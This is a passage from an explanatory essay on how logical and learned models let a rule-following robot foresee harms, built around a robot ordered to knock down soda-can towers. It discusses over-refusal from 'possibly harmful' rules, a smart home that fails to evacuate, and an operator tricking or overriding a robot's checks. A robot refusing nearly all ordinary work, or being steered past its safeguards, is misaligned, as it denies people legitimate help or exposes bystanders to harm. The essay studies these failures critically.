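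Researchers therefore developed logics that can withdraw conclusions, and many of these preferred whichever account of events involved the least change. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple case in which this fails, the Yale shooting problem. An agent loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a living person. The expected account is that the victim dies, but in another account the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) explains that each account contains a change that the other lacks, so the logic has no reason to prefer either. A robot that reasoned this way could have a rule against killing and still be unable to conclude that shooting would kill.

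### One axiom for each fact

In 1991 Ray Reiter published a solution that stays within classical logic. For each changeable fact, the programmer writes a single statement, a successor-state axiom, that covers everything that can make the fact true or false. For "the red tower is standing", it is:

∀a ∀s (standing(red, do(a, s)) ↔ standing(red, s) ∧ a ≠ knock_down(red) ∧ ¬(a = go_straight ∧ in_front(red, s)))

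Under the axiom, the red tower is standing after an action if and only if it was standing before, the action was not knocking it down, and the action was not going straight with the tower in front. If M1 learned to rebuild towers, the programmer would add "or the action was rebuilding it" to the right-hand side. The axiom has no term for turning left, but it holds for every action a, so M1 can derive that turning left leaves the tower standing. M1 must also know that turning left is neither going straight nor knocking the tower down, so the method includes statements that actions with different names are different.

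Apart from the statements about names, Reiter's method needs F + A axioms, with one for each changeable fact and one for each action stating when the action is possible (Soutchanski, 2025, *Introduction to Situation Calculus*). M1 therefore needs 9 axioms instead of 40, and the robot with 100 actions and 100 facts needs 200 instead of 20,000.

M1 can now judge the two orders before it moves, through a procedure called regression. It starts from the question about the future and uses the axioms to replace it, step by step, with a question about the present:

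1. The red tower will be standing after both orders if, after the turn, it is standing and not in front of M1.
2. It will be standing after the turn if it is standing now.
3. It will be in front after the turn if it is on M1's left now. This comes from the successor-state axiom for "in front".

So the tower survives only if it is not on M1's left now. It is on the left, and M1 refuses.

The method keeps the axioms short only if few actions affect each fact, and that depends partly on how the programmer describes the room. A left turn changes which towers are in front of M1, beside it and behind it. If M1 instead stores the towers' positions on a map, along with its own position and heading, the turn changes only the heading. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar point by inventing a property: a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's refrigerator is switched on. Switching the refrigerator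 off then changes a fact about every particle, so whether most actions leave most things unchanged depends on which properties one counts.

A more serious weakness, for a robot with a prohibition, is that the sign ↔ is correct only if the programmer has listed every way the fact can change. Reiter's method spares the programmer only from writing down what doesn't change. If the programmer forgets the part about going straight, M1 can prove that the tower will still be standing after it goes straight, whereas if line 5 were simply missing, M1 couldn't derive what would happen to the tower. Under the strict default of Bringsjord and colleagues, M1 without line 5 would stay where it was, because it couldn't prove that going straight is permissible. With the incomplete axiom it can prove this, so it drives through the tower.

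Soutchanski writes that the approach solves the frame problem only "sometimes", for simple actions performed one at a time, with definite results and no duration. The programmer must also have included any indirect effects, such as one tower toppling into the next, in the effect rules. Going straight meets these conditions only roughly, because it is a continuous movement and whether it reaches the tower depends on how far M1 goes. If M1 bumps the tower slowly, the cans may or may not fall. Brachman and Levesque note that an effect rule with alternative results, as for a coin toss, doesn't fit the required form.

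Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe other models that can represent uncertain results. One lists the possible results of an action, and another gives each result a probability. In their example, an order to shut down a computer works with probability 0.9 and leaves it on with probability 0.1. If M1 had such probabilities for slow bumps, the prohibition would also have to specify how large a risk to someone else's tower is acceptable.

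### Conditions that nobody listed

Line 5 isn't strictly true even for a fast robot. The tower will stay up if someone has glued the cans together and bolted them to the floor, if M1's battery dies on the way, or if its wheels slip. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to have its normal effect. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues illustrate it with a light switch that doesn't work because a war has destroyed the power line to the house. They think the problem comes with modelling in general, since any description of a situation leaves something out.

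The usual response is to leave out unlikely conditions on purpose. Soutchanski's lecture ignores all "minor" qualifications and treats the listed conditions as complete. The effect on a prohibition depends on which rule has the gap. If line 5 omits the glue and the bolts, M1 refuses to drive at a tower that would have survived, which is over-refusal but leaves the tower intact. A gap in a rule that treats an action as harmless can lead to damage. If the rule that turning left leaves towers standing omits the case where M1 is carrying a broom handle, M1 can derive that the red tower is safe and then knock it over with the handle. The emergency exception has the same weakness. M1 would destroy Dana's tower because it predicts that it will reach the person who has collapsed, but it might then get stuck in the cans.

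According to course slides from York University, people usually assume that no exceptional condition holds until they learn of one, and then they take it into account. A programmer can imitate this by adding "unless there is a known exception" to an effect rule. The robot then doesn't have to prove in advance that nobody has glued the tower down. But it can use only the exceptions that somebody has described to it in terms it can process.

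Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues trace the qualification problem to McCarthy's *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). McCarthy distinguishes which facts about the world a program needs from how it uses them to find a solution. A robot can have every fact and rule it needs and still fail because it doesn't work out the important consequence in time.

### Finding the relevant consequences in time

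The best-known illustration is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story about three robots in *Cognitive Wheels*. The robot R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out brings the bomb along. Its designers then build R1D1, which works out the consequences of its actions, but it is still working through irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off. Their next robot, R2D1, sorts the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones, but it runs out of time while noting all those it should ignore.

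Briggs calls R1 a cousin of M1, then supposes that programmers have given M1 every rule it could need. M1 would then resemble R1D1 and R2D1, because the number of ways an operator might trick it grows explosively. Four movement orders can form 4¹⁰, or more than a million, sequences of ten. Briggs gives the example of a robotic weapon that calculates millions of ways its operators might misuse it when it should be defending them from an attack. Decision-makers might then prefer to leave out the ethical checks.

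M1 can partly avoid this problem by checking each order when it arrives, so it doesn't have to foresee every trick. Checking one order against the successor-state axiom for one tower takes very little computation. But if the robot looks only one step ahead, the operator can steer it into a corner where every move, including backing out, hits someone's tower.

Briggs discusses two measures that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for imperfect ethical software. One lets a human override the software after entering credentials, which the system saves for later review. Arkin meant the override for wrong ethical verdicts, and Briggs notes that it would also help when a robot is stuck calculating. In the soda-can room, however, it would help the operator, the person the red tower needs protection from. The other measure is a "guilt" counter that goes up when the robot learns it has done wrong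 and makes it act more cautiously. The counter works without anyone identifying the missing rule, but only after the first tower has fallen.

Researchers disagree about how much of the frame problem remains unsolved. Shanahan's encyclopedia entry describes the technical problem of stating non-effects concisely in logic as "more-or-less solved". Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, agrees that successor-state axioms solve the problem of representation, but argues that a problem of inference remains. To work out the state of the room after ten orders, M1 has to trace every fact back through all ten, although most orders don't change most facts. Thielscher instead proposes axioms that update a description of the whole state, so that facts no action changes carry over.

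Many AI programs similarly save work by changing only the entries that an action affects. McDermott calls this the "sleeping dog" strategy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. It doesn't check whether there is a spoon in the cup, because its goal has nothing to do with spoons.

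A filter based on the goal makes sense for a robot making tea, but a prohibition usually protects things that have nothing to do with the goal. When the operator orders M1 to knock down the green tower, such a filter would ignore the red tower because it plays no part in that goal. M1 would do better to start from the prohibition and check, for each tower that belongs to someone other than the operator, whether the planned action would knock it down. This takes one check per protected tower, and M1 never has to consider the colour of the walls, as R1D1 might.

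This works because the soda-can room contains few kinds of things and the rule names the only one that matters. If the rule protects property in general, the relevant facts could include whether a glass is near a table edge, whether paint is wet or whether a cable leads to someone's freezer. Fodor argued that there is no limit in advance to what might be relevant to an action's consequences, and that the engineer, like Hamlet, has to know when to stop thinking. McDermott replied that people also miss consequences, even when they have all the information they need, so a robot that sometimes stops thinking too early would be no worse. Fodor answered that this doesn't tell anyone where the robot should stop. Both points seem right. A designer can accept that M1 will sometimes be wrong, but still has to choose which consequences it checks, and the rule gives no protection against the others.

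Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, takes up the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's diagnosis that the frame problem results partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. Situated robotics, which Wheeler favours, links a robot's sensors more directly to its movements. A reflex that stopped M1 whenever something was close ahead would spare the red tower without any effect rule. But it would also stop M1 at the green tower, which the operator wants down, because M1 can't tell who owns an object from its distance. Dreyfus complained that the early robots of this kind responded only to "fixed isolable features of the environment".

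### A robot at the edge of a table

The NAO robot that declined to walk off a table combined ethical rules in its knowledge base with a sensor check built into one of its movements. Briggs and Scheutz (2015) describe it in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*.

In the software, a belief component stores facts and rules. It handles two of the robot's five conditions for accepting an order: that its role obliges it to obey and that the order is permissible. A goal manager stores the scripts for the robot's actions and runs them. The main rules are these, with the rule about supervisors slightly simplified and E standing for "moving one metre possibly harms the robot":

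| Rule | In words |
|---|---|
| obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ) | An agent adopts a goal if it has a duty to pursue it and no permission to leave it undone. |
| want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ) | An agent has a duty to do what its supervisor wants, except for goals that only an administrator may set. |
| unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α per(α, ¬φ) | Every agent has permission not to pursue an unsafe goal. |
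| ∃α hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α))) ⇒ unsafe(φ) | A goal is unsafe if it could harm any agent. |
| ahead(noSupport) ∧ ¬∃exception(E) ⇒ E | If there is no support ahead and no exception, moving one metre could harm the robot. |

The last row is an effect rule and serves the same purpose as line 5 of M1. The other rows would apply to a robot in any surroundings, but only the last row connects walking forward with harm.

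In the demonstration, the robot sits down and stands up on command. Then the person tells it to walk forward, which the software interprets as a wish that the robot move one metre ahead. The knowledge base doesn't contain the fact that support is missing, so the effect rule doesn't apply. The robot can't derive that the goal is unsafe, so the order passes the permissibility check. The goal manager starts the script for walking forward, which switches on the sonar to look for hazards. The sonar detects no support, and the script stops. The goal manager marks the goal as failed and records in the knowledge base that there is no support ahead and that this is why the goal failed. The robot answers, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

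When the person repeats the order, the knowledge base contains the fact that support is missing. The robot derives from the rules that moving one metre could harm it, that the goal is therefore unsafe and that it may refuse. It replies, "But, it is unsafe," and never submits the goal to the goal manager.

The two refusals have different causes. When the person first gave the order, the ethical rules permitted the robot to walk off the table, and it stayed on only because a programmer had put a sonar check in the walking script. Without that check, it would have fallen, just as M1 drives into the red tower. Only the second refusal came from the ethical rules, and it depended on a fact the robot had learned from the failed attempt. A designer could avoid this by having the robot gather the facts its effect rules mention before it checks whether an action is permissible.

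The person then says, "I will catch you." The robot says "Okay" and walks forward when it receives the order again. The effect rule has an exception clause, so once the knowledge base contains an exception, the robot no longer derives that it could come to harm. The promise changes the prediction but not the norm against harm. Whether the robot should believe such a promise is a separate question about trust. When a tower's owner consents, by contrast, the tower still falls, but M1 no longer has a reason to prevent it.

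Briggs and Scheutz don't explain how the software turns the sentence "I will catch you" into an exception, or why the sonar check, which stopped the script the first time, didn't stop it again. The edge was still there, so either the script somehow used the exception or someone must have disabled the check.

The rules use the word "possibly" to treat any chance of harm as unsafe, which is the simplest way to handle uncertainty. This works in the demonstration because the robot has very few rules about what might cause harm. With rules for every hazard in a house, almost every movement could possibly harm someone, and the robot would refuse nearly everything. The rules also cover only harm to agents, so they would not stop this robot from driving through a tower of cans. To protect the red tower, the robot would need another principle about property and an effect rule for collisions with towers.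 Briggs and Scheutz report a similar demonstration in which the robot detected a possible collision with an obstacle.

They call the demonstrations proof-of-concept interactions and give no success rate. The part of the software that explains a refusal by looking up the facts behind it was handmade for these cases. They planned to test the system on a wide range of orders and circumstances in simulation, and then with people instructing a NAO robot to knock down towers of soda cans. The earlier soda-can experiments can't substitute for that test because, according to *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021), a hidden human operator controlled the robots, which did no moral reasoning of their own.

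## Harm that spreads from one object to another

When M1 knocks down the green tower, the green tower can knock down a blue one, which can then knock down Dana's red tower. The falls of the blue and red towers would be indirect effects, which are changes that an action causes through another change. Logicians also call them ramifications. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) describes a longer chain, in which someone flips a switch, a lamp goes out, a person in the dark runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the television implodes and activates the fire alarm.

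A programmer could add a clause to the red tower's successor-state axiom to cover knocking down the green tower while the blue tower stands between them. But the axiom would need another clause for every other way harm could reach the red tower.

### One rule for each link

Suppose one object in a room can affect another in four ways, by toppling onto it, knocking it off a shelf, spilling liquid on it or cutting its power. There are then 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 kinds of chain with up to three of these effects. A programmer who wrote a separate rule for each kind of chain would need 84 rules for every action that can start one, but a robot that can combine the effects itself needs only four rules, one for each effect.

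Thielscher makes a similar count for an electric circuit in which n sub-circuits share one switch. Each sub-circuit also has its own switch and lamp, and the lamp is on only if both switches are. Describing the complete result of flipping the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules, one for each combination of switch positions. Describing the separate links takes 4n rules. With ten lamps, that is 2,048 rules against 40. Adding a lamp could force the programmer to rewrite the rules for complete results, but would add only four link rules.

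The obvious way to write a link is as a general truth about the room:

fallen(green) ∧ within_reach(green, blue) → fallen(blue)

This doesn't work, because the formula also implies that if the green tower has fallen and the blue one is still standing, the blue one is not within reach. M1 could satisfy the formula by concluding that the green tower's fall moves the blue tower out of the way. In Thielscher's circuit, the same mistake lets a switch move by itself. If the second switch is on, the lamp is off, and someone turns on the first switch, the formula allows the lamp to light up, but it equally allows the second switch to turn off. Each outcome involves one further change, so preferring the smallest change doesn't rule out the wrong one.

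In the 1990s several researchers concluded that the rules have to state what causes what. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, added a predicate Caused(p, v, s) to the situation calculus, for a proposition p that something causes to have the truth value v in situation s. With it, a programmer can write that a switch in the "up" position causes a lamp to be on. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, count a change as an indirect effect only if the action causes it, and not merely if the action implies it. They write causal laws as rules of inference that work in one direction only. Thielscher's rules have the form "A causes B if C". For the towers, one is enough:

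fallen(x) causes fallen(y) if within_reach(x, y)

The robot starts with the direct effect of its action and applies the causal rules one at a time until it finds no further effects. Since x and y can be any two towers, this rule covers chains of any length.

### Three towers in a line

In an idealised example of the procedure, green, blue and red towers stand in a line, in that order. The gap between facing sides is 30 cm from green to blue and 40 cm from blue to red. Each tower is rigid and 36 cm high, about the height of three cans. A falling tower tips over its bottom edge without sliding, so it reaches 36 cm, and it knocks down any tower it touches. M1 pushes the green tower towards the blue one.

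| Step | Reach and gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (direct effect of the push) | The green tower falls. |
| 2 | 36 cm is more than 30 cm. | The blue tower falls. |
| 3 | 36 cm is less than 40 cm. | The red tower stays up, and no rule adds anything further. |

The operator owns both fallen towers, so M1 may obey.

McCain and Turner's definition of the next state provides a check on this result:

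S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L}

Here S is the old state, S′ the proposed new one, E the direct effect, and L any basic fact or its negation. The sign ⊢_C means "follows, given the causal rules C". The new state must contain exactly what follows from the direct effect and the facts that carry over unchanged. A state in which only the green tower is down fails because the causal rule implies that the blue tower is down too. A state with all three down fails because the red tower's fall is neither a direct effect nor the result of any rule. Only the state with the green and blue towers down and the red one standing meets the condition.

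Suppose M1's distances may be wrong by up to 5 cm. The first gap is then at most 35 cm, so the blue tower still falls. The second gap is between 35 and 45 cm, and the red tower is within reach at 35 cm, so M1 can conclude only that the red tower may fall. If all errors in that range are equally likely, there is a one in ten chance that the gap is under 36 cm.

Whether a falling tower can reach the next one is only a crude test, though. Across the 30 cm gap, the top of the green tower hits the blue one √(36² − 30²) ≈ 20 cm above the floor, which could well topple it. Across a gap of 35 cm, the top of the blue tower would hit the red one only about 8 cm up, on the bottom can, and a real tower might stay standing. On the other hand, the cans in a real falling tower separate and roll.

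The wording of a causal rule also matters. Lin's formalisation of a suitcase with two switches makes the suitcase "caused to be open" whenever both switches are up, and Peter Grünwald asked whether their merely being up causes anything. A rule about towers has to refer to the fall, which is a change. If the rule were that any tower within reach of a fallen one is down, M1 would infer that nobody can build a new tower next to a green one that has been lying there since yesterday. Thielscher's method records the changes an action has set off so far, and only those can trigger further changes.

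Two towers within reach of each other create a cycle, because either could bring down the other. *Causal Theories of Actions Revisited* reports that the approaches generally agree about rules without cycles but not about rules with them, and it proposes a repair that lets Lin's theory handle both. The approaches can also differ about brief events. In another of Thielscher's circuits, turning on a switch closes the lamp's circuit but also activates a relay, which opens that circuit again. The lamp may flash before the circuit opens, and a detector that registers the flash stays activated. A method that looks for the smallest change leaves the detector off, since the lamp is off both before and after. This omission is serious for a robot with a prohibition, because the final state can look harmless even when something bad happened before it.

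McCain and Turner also show what can go wrong if a programmer writes a prohibition as though it were a law of nature. In their example, an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and someone paints the first one yellow too. If the decree is written as an ordinary constraint on the state of the world, the logic implies that the second block stops being yellow. Likewise, if M1's knowledge base contained "Dana's tower is never down" as such a constraint, M1 could conclude that her tower will survive whatever M1 does. McCain and Turner instead write the decree as a rule from "both blocks are yellow" to "false", which can rule out actions but can't imply further changes.

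Thielscher notes in a footnote that causal rules don't help with effects that have no basis in the knowledge base. If M1 has no rule about rolling cans, the calculation above will never predict that a can rolls into the red tower.

### Simulating the outcome

A robot with a physical simulation needs no separate rule for each way harm can spread from one object to another. Alan Winfield and colleagues built such a robot around a consequence engine. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* reports their trials and verifies a version of the engine. The robot was an e-puck, a small, simple machine, which headed for a target while avoiding a hole. Other e-pucks represented humans moving towards the hole.

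The engine simulates every available action and scores the outcome for each party. In the suggested scoring, 0 means safe, 4 a collision and 10 a fall into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks from its normal safe actions. Otherwise it picks the action least bad for the human, even if the robot and the human collide. The version that ran on real e-pucks combined the dangers and the distance to the target in a weighted sum.

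With one "human", the robot moved into its path and diverted it every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of the runs, including both in 9%, and neither in about 42%. The results depended on noise, which "human" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both. Better prediction alone would not have given it more time.

M1's simulation would contain the three towers and the laws of motion. M1 could run it many times with slightly different distances, and in the idealised example the red tower would fall in about a tenth of the runs. But the simulation misses any object that isn't in the model and any harm that happens after it ends. Suppose a loose can is rolling at 20 cm per second towards a staircase one metre away, which it will reach in five seconds. A three-second simulation would end with the can still on the floor and nobody hurt. A longer simulation takes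 more computing time, and small early errors grow as it runs.

Programmers also have to describe the objects in such a simulation. A world model avoids some of this work by learning from recorded data to predict an action's results. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use one to filter the actions of a robot arm. A classifier learns which predicted states count as failures, and another component estimates whether the arm can still avoid them. If the arm is about to lose that ability, the filter substitutes a safer action. In their experiments, the filter guarded against spilling the contents of a bag and toppling cluttered objects, without a handwritten rule about toppling. The estimate isn't limited to a fixed number of seconds either, but its accuracy is limited by the data it was learned from.

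Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) address that weakness in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. A latent safety filter can confidently classify a dangerous situation as safe if nothing like it was in the training data. Their filter measures the world model's uncertainty and steers the robot away from situations the model can't predict well. This is sensible near a stack of unfamiliar objects, but a household robot meets unfamiliar objects all day, so the filter may restrict it too often.

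Developers can also use world models to look for unsafe behaviour before they deploy a robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, describes a system that generates video of what a robot would do in edited scenes, including scenes designed to provoke unsafe actions. The team compared the system's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots and found that it ranked different versions of the control software correctly. A correct ranking helps developers choose between versions, but it doesn't guarantee that the video shows where each can will land, and a video of fallen towers doesn't show which one was Dana's.

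### Constraints that name no object

A robot that can predict a chain of effects still has to decide which of them matter. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposes two general conditions that a planning program can check. Its examples include a software robot that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files, and a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

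The stronger condition is dont-disturb. For M1 it could be:

dont-disturb(standing(x) ∨ owns(operator, x))

The sign ∨ means "or", and x can be any tower. For each tower, no step of the plan may make the statement in brackets false if it was true at the start. A tower that someone else owns must therefore not fall, but if it was already down when M1 got its orders, M1 has done nothing wrong. Dont-disturb conditions can never conflict with each other, because a robot that changes nothing satisfies them all.

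Whenever the planner considers an action, it compares each effect with each condition. This takes time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the condition. If an effect would break a condition, the planner has four options:

| Option | What the planner does | Example with the towers |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | It accepts the effect, because it was already true at the start. | The red tower was already down. |
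| Confront | It first removes the circumstance on which the effect depends. | M1 moves the green tower away before felling it. |
| Evade | It satisfies the condition in another way. | The operator buys the red tower from Dana first. |
| Refuse | It drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal. | M1 pushes the green tower in the other direction. |

The file-deleting robot can use evasion by backing up a file before it deletes it. If no safe plan exists, dont-disturb overrides the order.

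The weaker condition, restore, allows the robot to make a mess as long as it cleans up afterwards. Under restore, M1 could knock down Dana's tower and rebuild it. Whether she would accept that is the earlier question of what counts as destroying a tower. Orders take priority over restore, so M1 would leave the tower down if the order required it. Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds steps for cleaning up, so it can choose a method that makes a permanent mess even when another method would make none. They report that this didn't happen in the cases they studied, because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

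Weld and Etzioni exclude general laws, including causal rules, from their planner's model. They require each action's description to list everything the action changes, so a programmer would have to list the blue and red towers under "knock down the green tower". They also assume that the robot has complete information and causes every change itself. The lack of causal rules seems fixable, since M1 could use such rules to derive the indirect effects and then check the whole list of effects against dont-disturb. The assumption of complete information is much harder to give up, and Weld and Etzioni call weakening it the most important open question.

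A dont-disturb condition does not name a particular tower, but someone still has to decide that towers need protection. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, have tried to avoid having to specify what needs protection. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) reduce the reward when an action makes states of the world harder to reach than if the agent had done nothing.

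Suppose M1 can push any of the three towers in any direction but can't rebuild one. Each tower is up or down, so there are eight states, all reachable at the start. If M1 fells only the green tower, the four states with that tower down remain reachable. Ignoring how long it takes to reach each state, the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If the green tower knocks down the blue one as it falls, only two states remain reachable, and the penalty is 6/8 = 0.75. M1 would therefore push the green tower away from the blue one, even with no rule about the blue tower.

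However, the penalty for knocking down only the red tower is also 0.5. The penalty is the same for Dana's tower and the operator's. If M1 learned to rebuild towers, the penalty for knocking down any of them would be zero. A programmer could give Dana's tower a higher weight, but M1 would then need data identifying which tower is hers.

Much of the work on such penalties has gone into deciding what to compare the agent's actions with. If they are compared with the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, it could take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person eats it. If they are compared with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could put the vase back afterwards, because the vase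 would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the reason to put the vase back.

The repair handles delayed harm poorly. Suppose an agent opens the front door on its way out, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by Krakovna and colleagues, instead proposes rewarding the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, counting only tasks that would also have been achievable without its interference.

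*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) proposes penalising an agent for changes in its ability to pursue a set of other goals, which can be random. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports a test of the idea in a game based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which patterns grow and die by simple rules. A single random extra goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects, which is surprisingly good for a method that contains no information about what people value. But the method preserves the agent's own options, and Dana might care about her tower for reasons that don't affect anything M1 could ever do.

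### How far down the chain the robot answers

An article in The Conversation about the research behind the Tufts robots describes a child who asks a robot to play catch in front of an open window. The robot throws the ball, the child ducks on purpose, and the ball flies out. It might land in the yard or make a driver swerve and crash. To foresee this, the robot has to predict what the child intends as well as where the ball will go.

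Thielscher suggests that one step of a prediction should cover everything that happens until someone can intervene. This works well for falling towers, where usually nobody intervenes. For the ball, the step would end in mid-air, since the child can still catch it. A robot that checked only one step would find nothing wrong with the throw.

That guideline is for dividing up time, and it doesn't settle who is responsible for what happens later. The robot hasn't necessarily caused everything further down the chain. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, agrees that people usually trace causes along such chains, and usually correctly. For example, cold weather stiffened a space shuttle's O-rings, gas leaked, the fuel tank failed and the shuttle exploded, so the cold was a cause of its destruction. In Gallow's exception, Soviet missiles in Cuba led to American plans for an invasion,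 which led to secret negotiations, in which the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles, but the missiles' presence in Cuba didn't cause their removal. Similarly, if M1's clumsy push alarms Dana into moving her tower to safety, M1 deserves no credit for the tower's survival.

A simple test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the action. It fails when two causes are each sufficient for the outcome. If M1 and a second robot drive into the red tower at the same moment, the tower would have fallen even if one of them had been absent, so neither counts as a cause by this test. According to Andreas and Guenther (2022), more sophisticated accounts handle such cases by checking whether the outcome depends on the action under some other circumstances, here with the second robot out of the way. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) recounts three closely related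 definitions of actual causation that Judea Pearl proposed, the later ones with Joseph Halpern.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) build on this work in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than both a default level and the outcome of an alternative action. Without the default, M1 would count as harming Dana if it didn't build her a second tower that would make her happier. Her default is having one tower, so M1 harms her if it fells her only tower, but not if it leaves her with just one. The definition needs numbers for how good each outcome is for Dana, and somebody has to choose the default.

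By this definition, the robot's throw and the child's duck both harm the driver who crashes. *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by Chockler and Halpern, helps to separate the two acts. It sets an agent's responsibility at 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. Two robots that hit the red tower together are each responsible to degree 1/2, while the robot with the ball and the child are each fully responsible. Blame is the responsibility an agent should have expected, given its beliefs. If the robot thought there was a 5% chance that the child would duck and cause a crash, its blame is 0.05. The child, who planned to duck, may be far more to blame.

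Applied literally, this would excuse M1 for driving into the red tower, because M1 did not believe that going straight would destroy anything. A more sensible test would be what M1's programmers should have expected. To decide whether to throw, the robot needs only its estimate of the danger, and how blame is shared matters afterwards.

Some harm comes from a combination of actions. In the article's example, a kitchen robot standing behind a human chef is ordered to lift a knife and walk forward. Either action alone is harmless. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore judge whole plans. One of their principles rejects a plan if it ends in a harm that the robot could have avoided by leaving out some of the plan's actions. It rejects the knife plan because the chef would be unharmed if the robot left out either action.

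A plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰, or more than a million, subsets that the robot could leave out. If a harm would not have occurred without the robot, it is enough to compare the outcomes with and without the whole plan. The difficult cases are harms that would have happened anyway but that part of the plan would have prevented. Lindner and colleagues show that checking the do-no-harm principle is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every plan, though short plans may cause no trouble in practice. Checking only whether each action is acceptable in itself is easy, but it misses the harm in the knife example. Checking a plan against utilitarianism, which requires the best outcome that any plan could reach, is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself and probably harder than checking the do-no-harm principle.

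A principle about causal chains can also forbid too much. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that uses the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. During a fire at night, the house can turn on the lights so that people can see, leave and be safe. Safety counts +10 and having the lights on counts −1 because it uses electricity, for a total of +9. But having the lights on is a slightly bad consequence used as a means to the evacuation, so the doctrine forbids the plan and the house doesn't evacuate anyone.

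The system's developers hadn't expected this and couldn't agree on how to handle it. Dennis and Fisher are inclined to treat the electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. Its cost would then be a side effect, not a step in the causal chain that leads to safety, and the system would allow the plan. This seems right, but it means that whether the system allows an evacuation can depend on where a programmer draws an arrow in a diagram.

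### When harm is only possible

Under the rules of the NAO robot at the edge of the table, any order that could cause harm is unsafe, so a robot with many effect rules refuses too many orders. Indirect effects make this worse, because harm counts as possible even when it would take a long and unlikely chain of effects.

In the idealised example, the red tower has a one-in-ten chance of being within reach, and M1 refuses. If two more towers stood beyond the blue one, each with the same independent one-in-ten chance of being within reach, and Dana's tower were last, it would fall only if all three uncertain links held. The chance of that is one in a thousand, but M1 would still refuse, because both cases count as "possible". A robot applying this test to a game of catch could never throw the ball near an open window, even to a child who had caught it a hundred times.

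A probability threshold would help if it took the severity of the harm into account, since a one-in-a-thousand risk to a driver is more serious than the same risk to a tower. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern warn in *Quantifying Harm* (2023) that adding up everyone's expected harm can give inappropriate answers. The total may be small even when one person faces a serious risk.

The robot can often reduce the risk before it has to choose. Under the proposal in The Conversation article, a robot car would first try to drive around a dog asleep behind it, and refuse to move only if it couldn't. The robot with the ball could close the window. M1 could measure the gap between the blue and red towers again. If the second measurement also gives 40 cm, with an error of no more than 3 cm, the red tower is out of reach in the idealised room, and M1 can knock down the green one.

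## Objects the robot cannot see

Measuring a gap again helps only if M1 can see both towers. In one of Briggs's situations, the red tower stands immediately behind the green one, out of the camera's view. Even if programmers have given M1 effect rules good enough to derive that driving into one tower may knock down another behind it, M1 still drives through both, because its knowledge base has no record of a tower behind the green one. This problem is called occlusion, which occurs when something in front of an object hides all or part of it from the robot's sensors.

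### When a missing fact counts as false

M1's rule for moving ahead could be:

permitted(go_straight) ← not ∃x (in_path(x) ∧ protected(x))

The arrow ← means "if", and "not" means that M1 can't prove what follows (negation as failure). A tower is protected if its owner is not the operator and hasn't consented. It is in the path if M1, or a tower that M1 knocks over, would hit it. When M1 can see both towers, it derives in_path(red) and protected(red), so the rule doesn't permit it to go straight. When the green tower hides the red one, M1 still has the fact that Dana's red tower is protected, but it can't prove that the tower is in the path, so the rule permits it to go straight.

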